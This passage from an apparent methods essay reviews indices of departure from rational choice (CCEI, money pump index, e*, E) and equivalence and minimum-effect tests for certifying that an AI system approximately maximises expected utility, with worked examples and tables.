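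Matthew Polisson and John Quah defend the waste reading in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024). Economists measure how far a firm is from producing its output at the lowest cost, and the paper likewise treats a consumer as spending more than necessary to reach a level of utility. This interpretation also holds when the tester allows only a narrower class of utility functions, such as expected-utility functions. The minimum in the formula is reached at the utility function most favourable to the system, so 1 − CCEI is only a lower bound on the waste in the worst purchase. If the system has its own utility function, the waste measured by that function may be higher.

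#### The money pump index

The money pump index asks how much a trading partner could extract. In the first example, a trader could buy (4, 2) for $8 at the first set of prices and (2, 4) for $8 at the second. The system pays $10 for (2, 4) at the first set and $10 for (4, 2) at the second, so the trader could sell it both bundles and keep $4, or 20% of the $20 it spent. For a cycle of purchases x₁, x₂, …, xₘ, in which each was revealed preferred to the next and the last to the first, the index is

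MPI = Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ

where pₖ is the list of prices at purchase k, the dot stands for total cost, and xₘ₊₁ means x₁. The index adds up the savings around the whole cycle, while the CCEI depends on the smallest one.

The CCEI and the money pump index can give very different results. Suppose the system buys (2, 4) at prices of $1 and $2, then (3, 1) at prices of $3 and $1, again with $10 each time. The other bundle would have cost $5 the first time and $10 the second. The choices violate GARP, because the system could afford (2, 4) when it bought (3, 1) but had strictly preferred (2, 4) before. Yet any reduction in the second budget, however small, removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1. The money pump index is 25%, higher than in the example with a CCEI of 0.8.

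Andrews proves that a tester can avoid such ties by drawing prices independently from continuous distributions, provided each choice depends only on its own budget and spends all of it. Then, with probability one, the CCEI equals 1 only when GARP holds. Drawing prices this way doesn't help with near-ties. For example, with prices of $3.02 and $0.94 on the second occasion, the CCEI would be 0.98 and the money pump index 26%.

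For someone worried about exploitation, the money pump index is the more relevant of the two. But a dataset may contain millions of cycles, so the tester has to say whether the reported figure is the average or the worst. The index also can't detect failures specific to expected utility. For example, the single purchase of (2, 4) scores zero because it contains no cycle.

### How far prices or payoffs must be distorted

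Echenique and his co-authors argue that shrinking budgets is the wrong way to correct for violations of expected utility. A risk-averse maximiser facing two equally likely states chooses so that the ratio of u′, the extra utility per dollar, in the two states equals the ratio of the prices, and lowering the budget leaves relative prices unchanged. Their index, e*, therefore adjusts relative prices. It is the smallest number e for which the choices would fit expected utility after multiplying each relative price by some factor between 1/(1 + e) and 1 + e. A system that fits exactly has an e* of 0. They prove that distorting the system's beliefs about the states, or its utility in each state, instead of prices gives the same number.

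The earlier purchases of (2, 3) and (1, 4) pass GARP but not risk-averse expected utility, which would require u′(2)/u′(3) = 3 and u′(1)/u′(4) = 2. Under risk aversion, the second ratio can't be smaller than the first. The smallest change that fixes this divides the first ratio and multiplies the second by the same factor, so that both equal √6, or about 2.45. That factor is √1.5 ≈ 1.22, so e* is 0.22. For the dominated purchase of (2, 4) at prices of $1 and $2, the relative price has to change by a factor of two, so e* is 1.

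In three large online experiments, each person faced 25 two-state budgets. Only five of the 3,724 participants had an e* of exactly zero. Echenique and colleagues report medians of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 for the others, and say the magnitudes are hard to interpret. A value of 2.7 means that at least one relative price would have to change by a factor of 3.7 for the person's choices to fit expected utility. Because e* reflects the choices that fit worst, a high value doesn't necessarily mean that someone is wildly irrational. In one experiment, 172 people had the same value, 3.59, because of a single budget on which one security cost 4.59 times as much as the other. Buying more of the costlier security on that budget is enough to produce that value. The most extreme prices in the experiment also set an upper limit on e*.

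de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, independently developed an index on the same principle. For risk-averse expected utility it equals e*/(1 + e*), which puts it between 0 and 1. They also prove that 1 − CCEI never exceeds their index for the same class of utility functions. A small distortion of prices therefore implies little waste, but little waste doesn't imply a small distortion. When they used their index and the CCEI to judge general consistency in one of these experiments, the two measures disagreed about which person was more rational in 15% of all pairings.

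#### Andrews's proposal and the index E

Andrews intends his continuous penalties for training AI systems as well as testing them, so they should fall gradually as behaviour improves. A drawback of e* for training is that it usually stays the same when a portfolio improves slightly, because the chosen payoffs affect it only through their order. The money pump index can jump when a choice changes slightly.

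His proposal has three parts. The first checks stated probabilities for a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If a system gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, someone who bets 50 cents against each at those odds gains 5 cents whether or not it rains, so the penalty is 0.05 per dollar staked. The second is 1 − CCEI for choices from budgets. The third covers choices under uncertainty, where a system might have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences but fail to combine them.

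For this third part Andrews defines an index E. It builds on a 2015 result by Echenique and Saito, which characterises the portfolio choices of risk-averse maximisers whose beliefs the tester doesn't know. In the example with (2, 3) and (1, 4), dividing one condition by the other cancels the beliefs and gives

[u′(2)/u′(1)] × [u′(4)/u′(3)] = 3/2

Each bracket compares a higher payoff with a lower one, so risk aversion makes it at most 1, and the product can't be 1.5. E weakens the test by ignoring comparisons between payoffs that are close together. At level e, a comparison counts only if e times the higher payoff exceeds the lower one. The contradiction requires both brackets, and the comparison of 4 with 3 stops counting when e falls to 0.75. E is the highest e at which no contradiction remains, so here it is 0.75.

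Andrews proves that E equals 1 exactly when the choices fit subjective expected utility with risk aversion, and that at fixed prices E changes continuously with the payoffs as long as they are all positive. Its scale is less natural than the CCEI's because it doesn't measure lost money. An E of 0.75 means that the contradictions disappear if the tester ignores payoff differences of up to 25%.

The next table compares five measures on four small sets of purchases, assuming two equally likely states. When there is no deviation, E and the measures in the second and third columns equal 1, while e* and the money pump index equal 0.

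| Purchases | CCEI | Expected-utility score | e* | E | Money pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) at $1 and $2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 4) at $1 and $2; (4, 2) at $2 and $1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| (2, 4) at $1 and $2; (3, 1) at $3 and $1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| (2, 3) at $3 and $1; (1, 4) at $2 and $1 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0 |

The first row has an E of 1 because a system that thought the second state was more likely could reasonably buy more of the second security. If the tester has told the system that the states are equally likely, E is too lenient a measure.

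In the last row, e* and E show a deviation but the expected-utility score doesn't, because it doesn't assume risk aversion. Both purchases are optimal for a utility function that rises steeply just before each whole dollar, most steeply before $2, and is nearly flat in between. Such tastes would be odd in a person. Echenique and colleagues defend assuming risk aversion partly by noting that people in their data rarely put everything into one security. There is no comparable evidence about AI systems in general, and expected utility theory allows any attitude to risk. The score that doesn't assume risk aversion is therefore better for certifying expected-utility maximisation, even though it doesn't count some peculiar behaviour as a deviation.

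### Why worst-case scores fall as choices accumulate

The CCEI, the two stricter scores, E and e* are all worst-case indices, so more choices can only worsen them or leave them unchanged. This is a weakness when queries are unlimited.

Adding a purchase can't lower 1 − CCEI, which is found by taking the maximum over purchases for each utility function and then the minimum of those maxima. A new purchase adds one number to each list, so each maximum stays the same or rises, and so does the minimum. The same argument applies to the dominance and expected-utility scores. For e*, the bound on price distortions has to hold for every choice. For E, each new choice can introduce contradictions but can't remove any.

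Dembo and colleagues measured how the number of choices affects the expected-utility score by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 25 choices from each subject's 50. The average score was 0.888 with 25 choices and 0.852 with all 50.

A simple example shows what happens with far more choices. A system with logarithmic utility repeatedly receives $10 to spend on two securities that pay out in equally likely states. One security costs $1 and the other $2, and either can be the cheaper one. The system normally spends $5 on each, which is optimal. On a random 1% of budgets, it buys 2 units of the cheaper security and 4 of the more expensive one, which wastes 20% of the budget. Its expected-utility score is 1 until the first mistake and 0.8 from then on. Its average waste, as a share of all spending, is 1% of 20%, or 0.2%.

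| Budgets | Chance that the score is still 1 | Average waste (standard deviation across samples) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.2% (0.63 points) |
| 50 | 61% | 0.2% (0.28 points) |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.2% (0.09 points) |
| 5,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ | 0.2% (0.03 points) |
| 1,000,000 | effectively zero | 0.2% (0.002 points) |

The system is more likely than not to get a perfect score with 50 budgets, but almost certain to get 0.8 with 500, although the system itself hasn't changed. If its mistakes varied in size, its score would keep falling as more costly ones turned up, toward the level set by the worst mistake it could make on such budgets. The worst-case score therefore still depends on sample size, though in a different way from the exact test. But it does measure the cost of mistakes, so a system that makes only small ones will keep a high score however many it makes.

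#### Fixing the number of choices

One remedy is to compare scores only when they come from the same number of choices and the same kind of budgets. With a large dataset, the tester can do this by subsampling, which means drawing many random sets of, say, 50 choices, scoring each set and reporting the average. For the system with 1% mistakes, the expected score is 0.92 with sets of 50 and 0.96 with sets of 25, so the tester has to report the set size. When the set size is fixed, more queries don't lower the expected score. A million choices make 20,000 separate sets of 50, which give the average score a standard error of about 0.0007.

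The tester should draw each set at random from the whole dataset. If each set contained only one wording or one session, a system that maximised a different utility function for each wording or session would score 1 on every set, and the average would not reflect the inconsistency.

Subsampling also reduces the influence of a single bad choice. *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990) does this differently, by calculating a separate efficiency figure for each purchase. The data came from 38 hospital patients who earned tokens and spent them on items such as cigarettes and candy over seven weeks, while prices changed. The lowest CCEI in the group was 0.81, but that patient's purchases were at least 99% efficient in six of the seven weeks and 81% efficient in the other, for an average of 97%.

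#### Averaging instead of taking the worst

An average-case measure replaces the maximum in the formula with an average over purchases. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* defines such an index, which divides the inefficiency of the whole dataset by total spending. If the tester draws budgets independently from a fixed distribution and the system's behaviour doesn't change, the average waste under any given utility function converges to a fixed value by the strong law of large numbers. Under mild conditions, the minimum over utility functions converges too. This minimum is slightly too low in small samples, because the utility function can be fitted partly to the mistakes, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

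Average waste, unlike a worst-case score, can hide rare but large mistakes. The system that wastes 20% of the budget on 1% of budgets has the same average waste as one that wastes 0.2% of every budget. But a trading partner who offered only the budgets that cause mistakes could take 20% from the first system and only 0.2% from the second. To distinguish them, the tester can also report a high percentile of the waste, such as the level that the system exceeds on only one budget in a thousand. Like the average, a percentile normally settles to a fixed value as queries accumulate, so the tester can estimate both as precisely as the number of queries allows.

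## How can a test support approximate expected-utility maximisation?

A small estimated deviation doesn't show that the true deviation is small, because a few queries can produce a small estimate by chance. A non-significant result on the conventional test doesn't show this either, because it may only reflect a small sample. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reading such results as "no effect" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. In *Equivalence Tests*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one social psychology journal, and almost all of them drew that conclusion from a non-significant test.

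Hodges and Lehmann (1954), in *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses*, distinguished statistical significance from material significance, much as Varian later did in economics. They modified the standard tests so that the null hypothesis covers a range of values, for example that the means of two populations differ by no more than a stated amount. For a common-ratio pair with a margin of five percentage points, such a null is

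H₀: −0.05 ≤ p₁ − p₂ ≤ 0.05

The range from −0.05 to 0.05 is the tolerance band. The five-point margin is only an illustration, since choosing a margin is a separate problem. A system with choice probabilities of 70% and 69% satisfies this null hypothesis, so collecting more queries no longer leads the test to reject the hypothesis.

This removes the certain rejection of nearly coherent systems, but a pass still isn't evidence of conformity. A system with choice probabilities of 70% and 62% is outside the band, yet with 100 queries per problem it would pass about 93% of the time. To support a certificate, the tester has to exchange the two hypotheses, so that the null is a deviation outside the band:

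H₀: p₁ − p₂ ≤ −0.05 or p₁ − p₂ ≥ 0.05

A test of this null is an equivalence test. Rejecting the null supports the claim that the gap is smaller than the margin, and a tester with too little data fails to establish anything. *On Optimal Tests for General Interval-Hypotheses* (Mehring, 2014) presents the two kinds of test as differing only in which hypothesis is the null.

### Two one-sided tests

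The most common equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure, which pharmaceutical researchers use to show that two drug formulations have equivalent effects. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits it to the statisticians Schuirmann and Westlake, although Mehring also cites Hodges and Lehmann for it.

The tester fixes the margin before seeing the data, queries the system n times with each problem, and computes the observed gap and its standard error:

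SE = √[(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁) + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)) / n]

The procedure then compares the observed gap with each edge of the band:

T_L = (p̂₁ − p̂₂ + 0.05) / SE

T_U = (p̂₁ − p̂₂ − 0.05) / SE

If T_L is above 1.645, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the true gap is −0.05 or lower. If T_U is below −1.645, the tester rejects the hypothesis that it is 0.05 or higher. The tester concludes equivalence only if both hypotheses are rejected. Each test uses the full 5% level because the true gap can't be beyond both edges at once, so at most one rejection can be a mistake.

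Suppose 2,300 queries per problem give observed shares of 70% and 69%. The standard error is 0.0136, so T_L is 4.4 and T_U is −2.9, with p-values of about 0.000005 and 0.0016. Both tests reject, so the tester can declare equivalence. Lakens recommends reporting only the larger p-value, because if that test is significant, the other is too.

A confidence interval gives the same decision. The tester computes a 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed gap, and declares equivalence if the whole interval lies inside the band. In this example the interval runs from −1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. A 90% interval gives a 5% test because each end has a 5% chance of falling on the wrong side of the true gap, and for any given true gap only one end can cause a false declaration of equivalence.

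Lakens discusses a psychology study which reported that people exposed to organic food made much harsher moral judgements than a control group. In a replication with 184 people, the two groups' averages were 5.22 and 5.25 on a seven-point scale, which did not differ significantly. With a margin of 0.384 points, the two one-sided tests gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. These results supported the claim that any effect was smaller than the margin, which the non-significant difference alone would not have justified.

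The normal approximation fails if the system never varies its answers, because the estimated standard error is then zero and a tester using the formula would declare equivalence after a few queries. An exact calculation avoids this. If the true gap were at least five points, the chance of getting the same answer every time when each problem is asked n times would be at most 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. A tester who doesn't know whether the system's answers vary therefore needs 59 unanimous answers to each problem before declaring equivalence.

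The procedure also works with other measures of deviation that have a reliable standard error. Average waste, for example, can't be negative, so a single one-sided test against the upper edge is enough. But equivalence testing still needs a noise model. The system with p₁ = 70% and p₂ = 69% is one point from p₁ = p₂. Under logit noise, a maximiser with a p₁ of 70% would have a p₂ of 55.3%, so the same system deviates by almost 14 points, far outside a five-point band.

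### Why more queries now help a coherent system

For a system with choice probabilities of 70% and 69%, the nearer edge of the band is four percentage points away. The number of queries needed for a given power depends on this distance. With d for the true gap and Δ for the margin, 90% power at the 5% level requires

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² σ² / (Δ − |d|)²

or about 2,300 queries per problem. The formula counts only the nearer edge, which is accurate when the other is much further away. If the true gap is zero, the edges are equally distant, so each one-sided test needs 95% power for the pair to have 90%. That raises 1.28 to 1.645 and gives about 1,800 queries. Systems near the edge need far more, about 37,000 when the gap is four points and 3.7 million when it is 4.9.

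The table shows how often each test would give its verdict as the sample grows. In every column p₁ is 70%.

| Queries per problem | Exact test rejects (1-point gap) | Equivalent (1-point gap) | Equivalent (4-point gap) | Equivalent (5-point gap) | Equivalent (6-point gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 51% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 34% | over 99% | 45% | 5% | 0.1% |
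| 100,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 5% | effectively 0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 5% | effectively 0% |

With 100 queries per problem, the 90% interval is about 21 points wide and can't fit inside a ten-point band, so no system with choice probabilities like these could earn a certificate. Narrowing the interval enough takes about 460 queries per problem. Stopping early makes this test harder to pass, which isn't true of the exact test.

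The rest of the table follows from the strong law of large numbers, as in the proof for the exact test. If the true gap is inside the band, T_L rises without limit and T_U falls without limit, so the test almost surely reaches a point after which it always declares equivalence. If the true gap is outside the band, either T_L falls or T_U rises without limit, and the test eventually reaches a point after which it never declares equivalence. Only a system with a gap of exactly five points keeps a 5% chance of being declared equivalent. This case also depends on an exact value, but there is rarely any reason for a system's gap to equal the margin.

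Mehring notes that the procedure is stricter than its nominal level, because both tests must reject. With 500 queries per problem, a system exactly on the edge passes only 0.9% of the time instead of 5%. More powerful tests exist, including those Mehring derives, which have a false-pass rate of exactly 5% at both edges. The difference matters when the interval is nearly as wide as the band. By 1,000 queries, the simpler procedure's false-pass rate is 4.9%, so a tester with plenty of queries gains little from a more complicated test.

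Checking the data repeatedly is still a problem, but the risk is now a false certificate. If the gap is exactly five points, a tester who checks after every query and stops at the first success will almost surely certify the system eventually. A confidence sequence limits this risk. The tester certifies the system only when the latest interval lies inside the band, and if the true gap is outside the band, there is at most a 5% chance of that ever happening.

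### Four possible verdicts

A tester can run the exact test and the equivalence test on the same data. They test different hypotheses, so Lakens lists four possible results. The gap can be significantly different from zero, equivalent to zero for practical purposes, both, or neither. The exact test uses the 95% interval and the equivalence test uses the 90% interval. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

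| Verdict | Observed shares | Queries per problem | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70%, 69% | 100 | −9.7 to 11.7 | −11.8 to 13.8 |
| Equivalent only | 70%, 69% | 2,300 | −1.2 to 3.2 | −1.7 to 3.7 |
| Equivalent and significant | 70%, 69% | 1,000,000 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Significant only | 70%, 62% | 1,000 | 4.5 to 11.5 | 3.9 to 12.1 |

The first three rows have the same observed shares. The system would pass the conventional test in the first two rows and fail it in the third, where z is about 15. The equivalence test is inconclusive in the first row, and the system passes it in the other two. With a million queries per problem, the tester knows that the system isn't exactly coherent on this pair and that the gap is about one percentage point, well within the band. With unlimited queries, we should expect both findings for every system that conforms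 closely but not perfectly.

### Establishing a material violation

In the last row of the table, the tester knows the gap isn't zero but doesn't know whether it is larger than the margin, because the interval includes values on both sides of five points. Failing the equivalence test is therefore not evidence of a material violation.

To establish a material violation, the tester needs the kind of test that Hodges and Lehmann described, with the band as the null hypothesis. Psychologists call it a minimum-effect test. In *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025) trace the term to work by Murphy and Myors in 1999. The tester declares a material violation if the whole confidence interval lies outside the band. With observed shares of 70% and 62% and 10,000 queries per problem, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 6.7 to 9.3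 points, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the gap is within five points.

Riesthuis and Cribbie recommend a 95% interval here, although a 90% interval is enough for equivalence. If the band is very narrow compared with the standard error, a true gap inside it can by chance produce an interval entirely above or entirely below the band. With a 90% interval, each of these errors has a probability of about 5%, or about 10% in total. When the margin shrinks to zero, the rule with the 95% interval becomes the ordinary two-sided test of p₁ = p₂.

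Showing that a gap is large takes more data than showing that it exists. For the system with 70% and 62%, the exact test needs about 730 queries per problem to reach 90% power, and the minimum-effect test needs about 5,200. The minimum-effect test needs more because the gap is eight points from zero but only three from the edge of the band.

*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) combines the two tests into one procedure that checks whether an effect lies below, within or above the band. A tester can test all three regions at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons, because the true gap lies in only one region and a wrong verdict requires rejecting that one. As queries accumulate, the result settles on the right region unless the gap is exactly on an edge.

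A tester may also want a zone between the two verdicts. Mehring gives the example of a company that would stop developing a new drug if it were equivalent to an existing one and continue if it were clearly different. He places a region of indifference between those cases, where the data support neither decision. For a common-ratio pair, the tester could certify gaps below three points, report violations above five, and make no claim in between.

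### Many restrictions at once

A single common-ratio pair tests very little of expected utility theory, so a serious certificate would cover many pairs, each with its own margin. The null hypothesis is then that at least one gap is outside its margin. The tester runs an equivalence test on each pair at the 5% level and certifies the system only if every test rejects.

Each pair can be tested at the 5% level, however many pairs there are, because the system gets a certificate only if every test rejects. Testers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. But suppose the system shouldn't get a certificate because its gap on pair 17 is too large. It can get one only if the test of pair 17 wrongly rejects, which has a probability of at most 5%, and requiring the other tests to reject as well can only reduce that probability.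 Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and the two one-sided tests procedure is itself an example with two restrictions.

The tester loses power, because a coherent system now has many chances to fail. If each test has 90% power and the answers to different pairs are independent, a system inside all its margins passes all of ten tests 35% of the time and all of a hundred tests about three times in 100,000. The tester can recover the lost power by querying each pair more times. The next table gives the number of queries per pair needed for a 90% chance of passing every test when the choice probabilities are 70% and 69% on every pair.

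| Pairs | Queries per problem | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 4,100 | 83,000 |
| 100 | 5,900 | 1.2 million |
| 1,000 | 7,600 | 15 million |

The number of queries per problem rises slowly because the chance of failing an individual test falls exponentially with its sample size. A tester of an AI system might be able to collect 15 million answers, which an experiment on people could never do. A pair close to its margin is a bigger obstacle than a large number of pairs. If one of the hundred gaps were 4.5 points, that pair alone would need about 150,000 queries per problem for a 90% chance of passing.

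Testing for material violations, by contrast, requires a correction for the number of pairs. One positive result is enough to claim that at least one pair has a gap outside its margin, so the risk of a false positive grows with each pair tested. If all hundred gaps were exactly five points, a tester using 95% intervals would wrongly report at least one violation about 92% of the time. Dividing the 5% level by the number of pairs keeps the overall risk at or below 5%.

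### Random choice as the null hypothesis

In *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2025) also put the burden of proof on the claim of rationality, but their null hypothesis is that a consumer chooses at random. They conclude that the consumer approximately maximises utility only if the data reject this hypothesis. Their test uses the CCEI, the efficiency score for purchases from budgets.

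A random consumer, in their definition, picks the proportions in which to buy the goods without regard to prices or income, drawing them independently each time from a fixed but arbitrary distribution. If choices are made this way, the proportions bought on one occasion could equally well have appeared on any other. The tester therefore shuffles the observed proportions among the budgets, scales each bundle to use up its new budget, and calculates the CCEI of the shuffled data. The p-value is the share of all possible orderings, including the original, whose CCEI is at least as high as the one observed.

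The two purchases from the earlier example illustrate the procedure. A system with $10 bought 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second at prices of $1 and $2, then 4 and 2 when the prices swapped, for a CCEI of 0.8. Shuffling swaps the proportions between the two budgets, which gives bundles of 5 and 2.5 units at the first prices and 2.5 and 5 at the second. Neither bundle is affordable at the other's prices, so the shuffled data have a CCEI of 1. Both orderings score at least 0.8, so the p-value is 1 and the purchases are no evidence against random choice. The smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of orderings, so two purchases can't give a p-value below 50%. It takes at least four purchases, which have 24 orderings, to get below 5%.

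In the 2021 working-paper version, Cherchye and colleagues give an artificial example with nine purchases and a CCEI of 0.984. They calculated the CCEI for all 362,880 orderings of the purchases and found that 2.49% scored at least as high, so the test rejects random choice at the 5% level but not at 1%. Fifty purchases have more than 10⁶⁴ orderings, so for larger datasets they drew 10,000 orderings at random.

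They applied the test to an experiment in which people divided money between themselves and others at varying exchange rates, making 50 choices each. At the 5% level, it rejected random choice for 82% of the 76 subjects who could give to one other person, and for 92% of the 65 who could give to two. They also studied the grocery purchases of 494 consumers over two years. The median CCEI was 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, but the test rejected random choice for only 30% of them. At the observed prices and incomes, these consumers had few opportunities to contradict themselves, so random purchases would often have scored just as well.

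### Does the random-choice null also become easy to reject?

The test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting random choice at any sample size. Cherchye and colleagues also prove that its power against an approximate maximiser tends to one as the sample grows. They define an approximate maximiser using a utility function and a number e. On every budget, this consumer reaches at least the utility that a perfect maximiser could get with a fraction e of the money, and has some chance of choosing arbitrarily close to the best bundle. The proof also assumes that choices are independent and that prices vary enough.

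The test works for any e above zero. Suppose a system picks at random from the bundles that are at least as good as the best one it could buy with half its budget. It may waste up to half its money on every purchase, but given enough purchases, the test is almost certain to distinguish it from a random consumer. In the working paper's simulations, 20 purchases of two goods were enough to reject random choice 99% of the time for consumers with an e of 0.9.

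The random-choice null therefore has the same weakness as the exact expected-utility null, except that the error now favours the system. With unlimited data, the permutation test can certify systems that are barely coherent. The null requires the proportions to be exactly independent of the budgets, which is unlikely for a language model that calculates its answer from a prompt containing the prices. But the test doesn't detect every kind of dependence. A system that always bought more of whichever good cost more would usually score below its shuffled data, so the test would not reject.

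Some consistent choosers also look random by this definition. A system that always buys equal amounts of two securities has a CCEI of 1, but its p-value is also 1 however many choices it makes, because shuffling identical proportions changes nothing. Cherchye and colleagues rule out such preferences by assumption. They also describe a household in which Ann always buys two units of cereal and one of milk, Bob always buys one of cereal and two of milk, and each shops half the time. The household is a random consumer even though both have stable tastes. An AI system whose preferences varied between queries could look random for the same reason.

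The test's result also depends on how it defines a random consumer. The test can be changed so that random consumers pick the share of the budget to spend on each good instead of the proportions in which to buy them. A maximiser with logarithmic utility, facing two equally likely states, spends exactly half of every budget on each security. The modified test would be unable to distinguish this maximiser from a random consumer, because shuffling equal shares has no effect.

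Rejecting random choice is even weaker evidence of expected-utility maximisation, since the alternative hypothesis allows any well-behaved utility function. Suppose a system spends 20% of every budget on the first of two securities and 80% on the second. It always maximises ln x₁ + 4 ln x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two payoffs, so its CCEI is 1 on any set of budgets. With a large enough sample, the test will therefore reject random choice. But if the system knows that the two states are equally likely, its choices violate expected utility. For example, with $10 and prices of $1 and $2, it buys the dominated portfolio (2, 4).

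Cherchye and colleagues point out that the method can be adapted to other models with a suitable measure of fit, so a tester could replace the CCEI with an expected-utility score. Rejecting random choice would then show that the system's choices fit expected utility better than shuffled versions do, but not necessarily that they fit it well. For example, when Cherchye and colleagues allowed only quasi-linear utility functions in the grocery data, in which money left over for other goods adds to utility at a constant rate, the median score fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Yet the test rejected random choice for 39% of consumers, up from 30%.

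## How wide should the tolerance band be?

An equivalence test can show that a deviation is smaller than the margin, but the tester still has to justify the margin. Economists face the same problem with the CCEI, where a cut-off of 0.95 amounts to a margin of 5% of each budget. To defend their cut-offs, they have appealed to convention, the scores of random choosers, the limits of perception and the cost of mistakes.

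### Convention

In a footnote to his 1990 paper on optimising models, Varian wrote that what counts as a small departure from optimisation depends on the problem, but that 5%, the "magic number" of significance tests, was probably a reasonable choice. In his study of the 38 hospital patients, he took 95% efficiency as the critical value, "perhaps for sentimental reasons", and found that 98% of their weekly purchases reached it. Cherchye and colleagues found no consensus in the later literature, where most papers use cut-offs of 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99.

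A 5% margin on the CCEI is a share of someone's money, while the 5% in significance tests is an error rate, so a good value for one needn't be good for the other. A conventional cut-off prevents researchers from choosing one to suit their data only if there is a single convention. Varian's figures imply that 29 of the 38 patients pass with no allowance for waste, 34 at a cut-off of 0.95 and 37 at 0.90.

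### Comparison with random choosers

A margin is too wide if almost any behaviour fits inside it. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, note that it is hard to know whether data passing a revealed-preference test is a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes".

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed a way to check. The tester keeps the real budgets, replaces the real purchases with random ones, runs the test, and repeats this many times. The share of random datasets that fail is the test's power against random choice. Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv (2007) used this calculation to justify a cut-off of 0.90. According to Cherchye and colleagues, Choi's team had found that most random choosers in their experiment scored below 0.90.

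The same cut-off can exclude hardly anyone in another study. Sippel (1996), in *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency*, repeated Bronars's calculation at eleven cut-offs from 1 to 0.90, with 1,000 simulations for each of three sets of budgets. Almost 90% of the random data passed at 0.95, and over 97% passed at 0.90. One set of budgets came from the hospital patients. The economist James Cox had reported that 37 of the 38 patients passed at 0.90, and called their choices "highly consistent" with utility theory. But that is 97%, about the pass rate of random purchases from the same budgets. Sippel concluded only that the test couldn't rule out random choice by the patients.

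A simple example shows why the cut-off of 0.90 worked so differently in these studies. Suppose a chooser has $10 to spend on two goods each time. The goods cost $1 and $2 in half the choices, and the prices are swapped in the other half. A random chooser spends a uniformly random share of each budget on the cheaper good. At a cut-off of e, it fails if that share is below (2e − 1)/3 at least once under each set of prices. The table gives the percentage of random choosers that pass and the cut-off that would exclude 95% of them.

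| Budgets | Pass at 1 | Pass at 0.95 | Pass at 0.90 | Cut-off that excludes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 91% | 93% | none |
| 10 | 25% | 31% | 38% | none |
| 20 | 3% | 6% | 9% | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | effectively 0% | effectively 0% | effectively 0% | 0.51 |

With ten budgets, a quarter of random choosers satisfy GARP exactly, so no cut-off can exclude them. Even a cut-off of 0.90 excludes nearly all random choosers when there are 50 budgets. Sippel recommended replacing the allowance for waste with tests that model measurement error, but a tester would then have to decide how much error to allow, and it is easier to give an AI system more budgets.

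Unlimited queries therefore let a tester rule out random choosers but, as with the permutation test, they make doing better than random choice too weak a standard. With 1,000 budgets, a tester who only wanted to exclude random choosers could accept a CCEI of 0.51.

#### Predictive success

Beatty and Crawford built on a measure that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991:

predictive success = share of real datasets that pass − share of random datasets that pass

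When the measure is near 1, nearly all the real data pass and nearly all the random data fail. For the hospital patients at a cut-off of 0.90, it is close to zero. Widening the band lets more of both the real and the random data pass, so a tester can't raise the measure just by being more lenient.

The measure works for a group of choosers but is easy to misuse with a single system, whose pass rate is either 0 or 1. Suppose a tester sees a gap of 30 percentage points on a common-ratio pair, then sets the margin just above it. If random choosers are equally likely to have any pair of choice probabilities, a margin of Δ passes a share 1 − (1 − Δ)² of them, which here is 51%. The system passes, so its predictive success is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49, which looks respectable despite the very large gap.

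#### Which random or rival choosers?

Cherchye and colleagues object that the result of Bronars's calculation depends on the distribution of the random purchases, and that real consumers may choose quite differently even if they choose at random. Some researchers have instead drawn the random purchases from people's actual choices. Hjertstrand (2021), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, simulates consumers who allocate only part of their spending at random and plots the test's power as that part grows.

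The choice of comparison matters even more for a common-ratio pair. A system that tosses a fair coin has a gap of exactly zero and passes at every margin, so the tester needs a comparison system that has preferences. Suppose a prospect-theory chooser distorts probabilities slightly, with the weighting function w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.9), which treats an 80% chance as about 77%. It prefers the $3,000 option in the first problem if u($3,000)/u($4,000) is above 0.772, and in the second problem if the ratio is above 0.825. If the ratio is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.75 to 1, only 21% of such choosers fall between these thresholds and switch between the problems. With a constant error rate, the other 79% have equal choice probabilities in both problems and pass at any margin. Adding pairs with other probabilities and prizes would make more of these choosers switch at least once.

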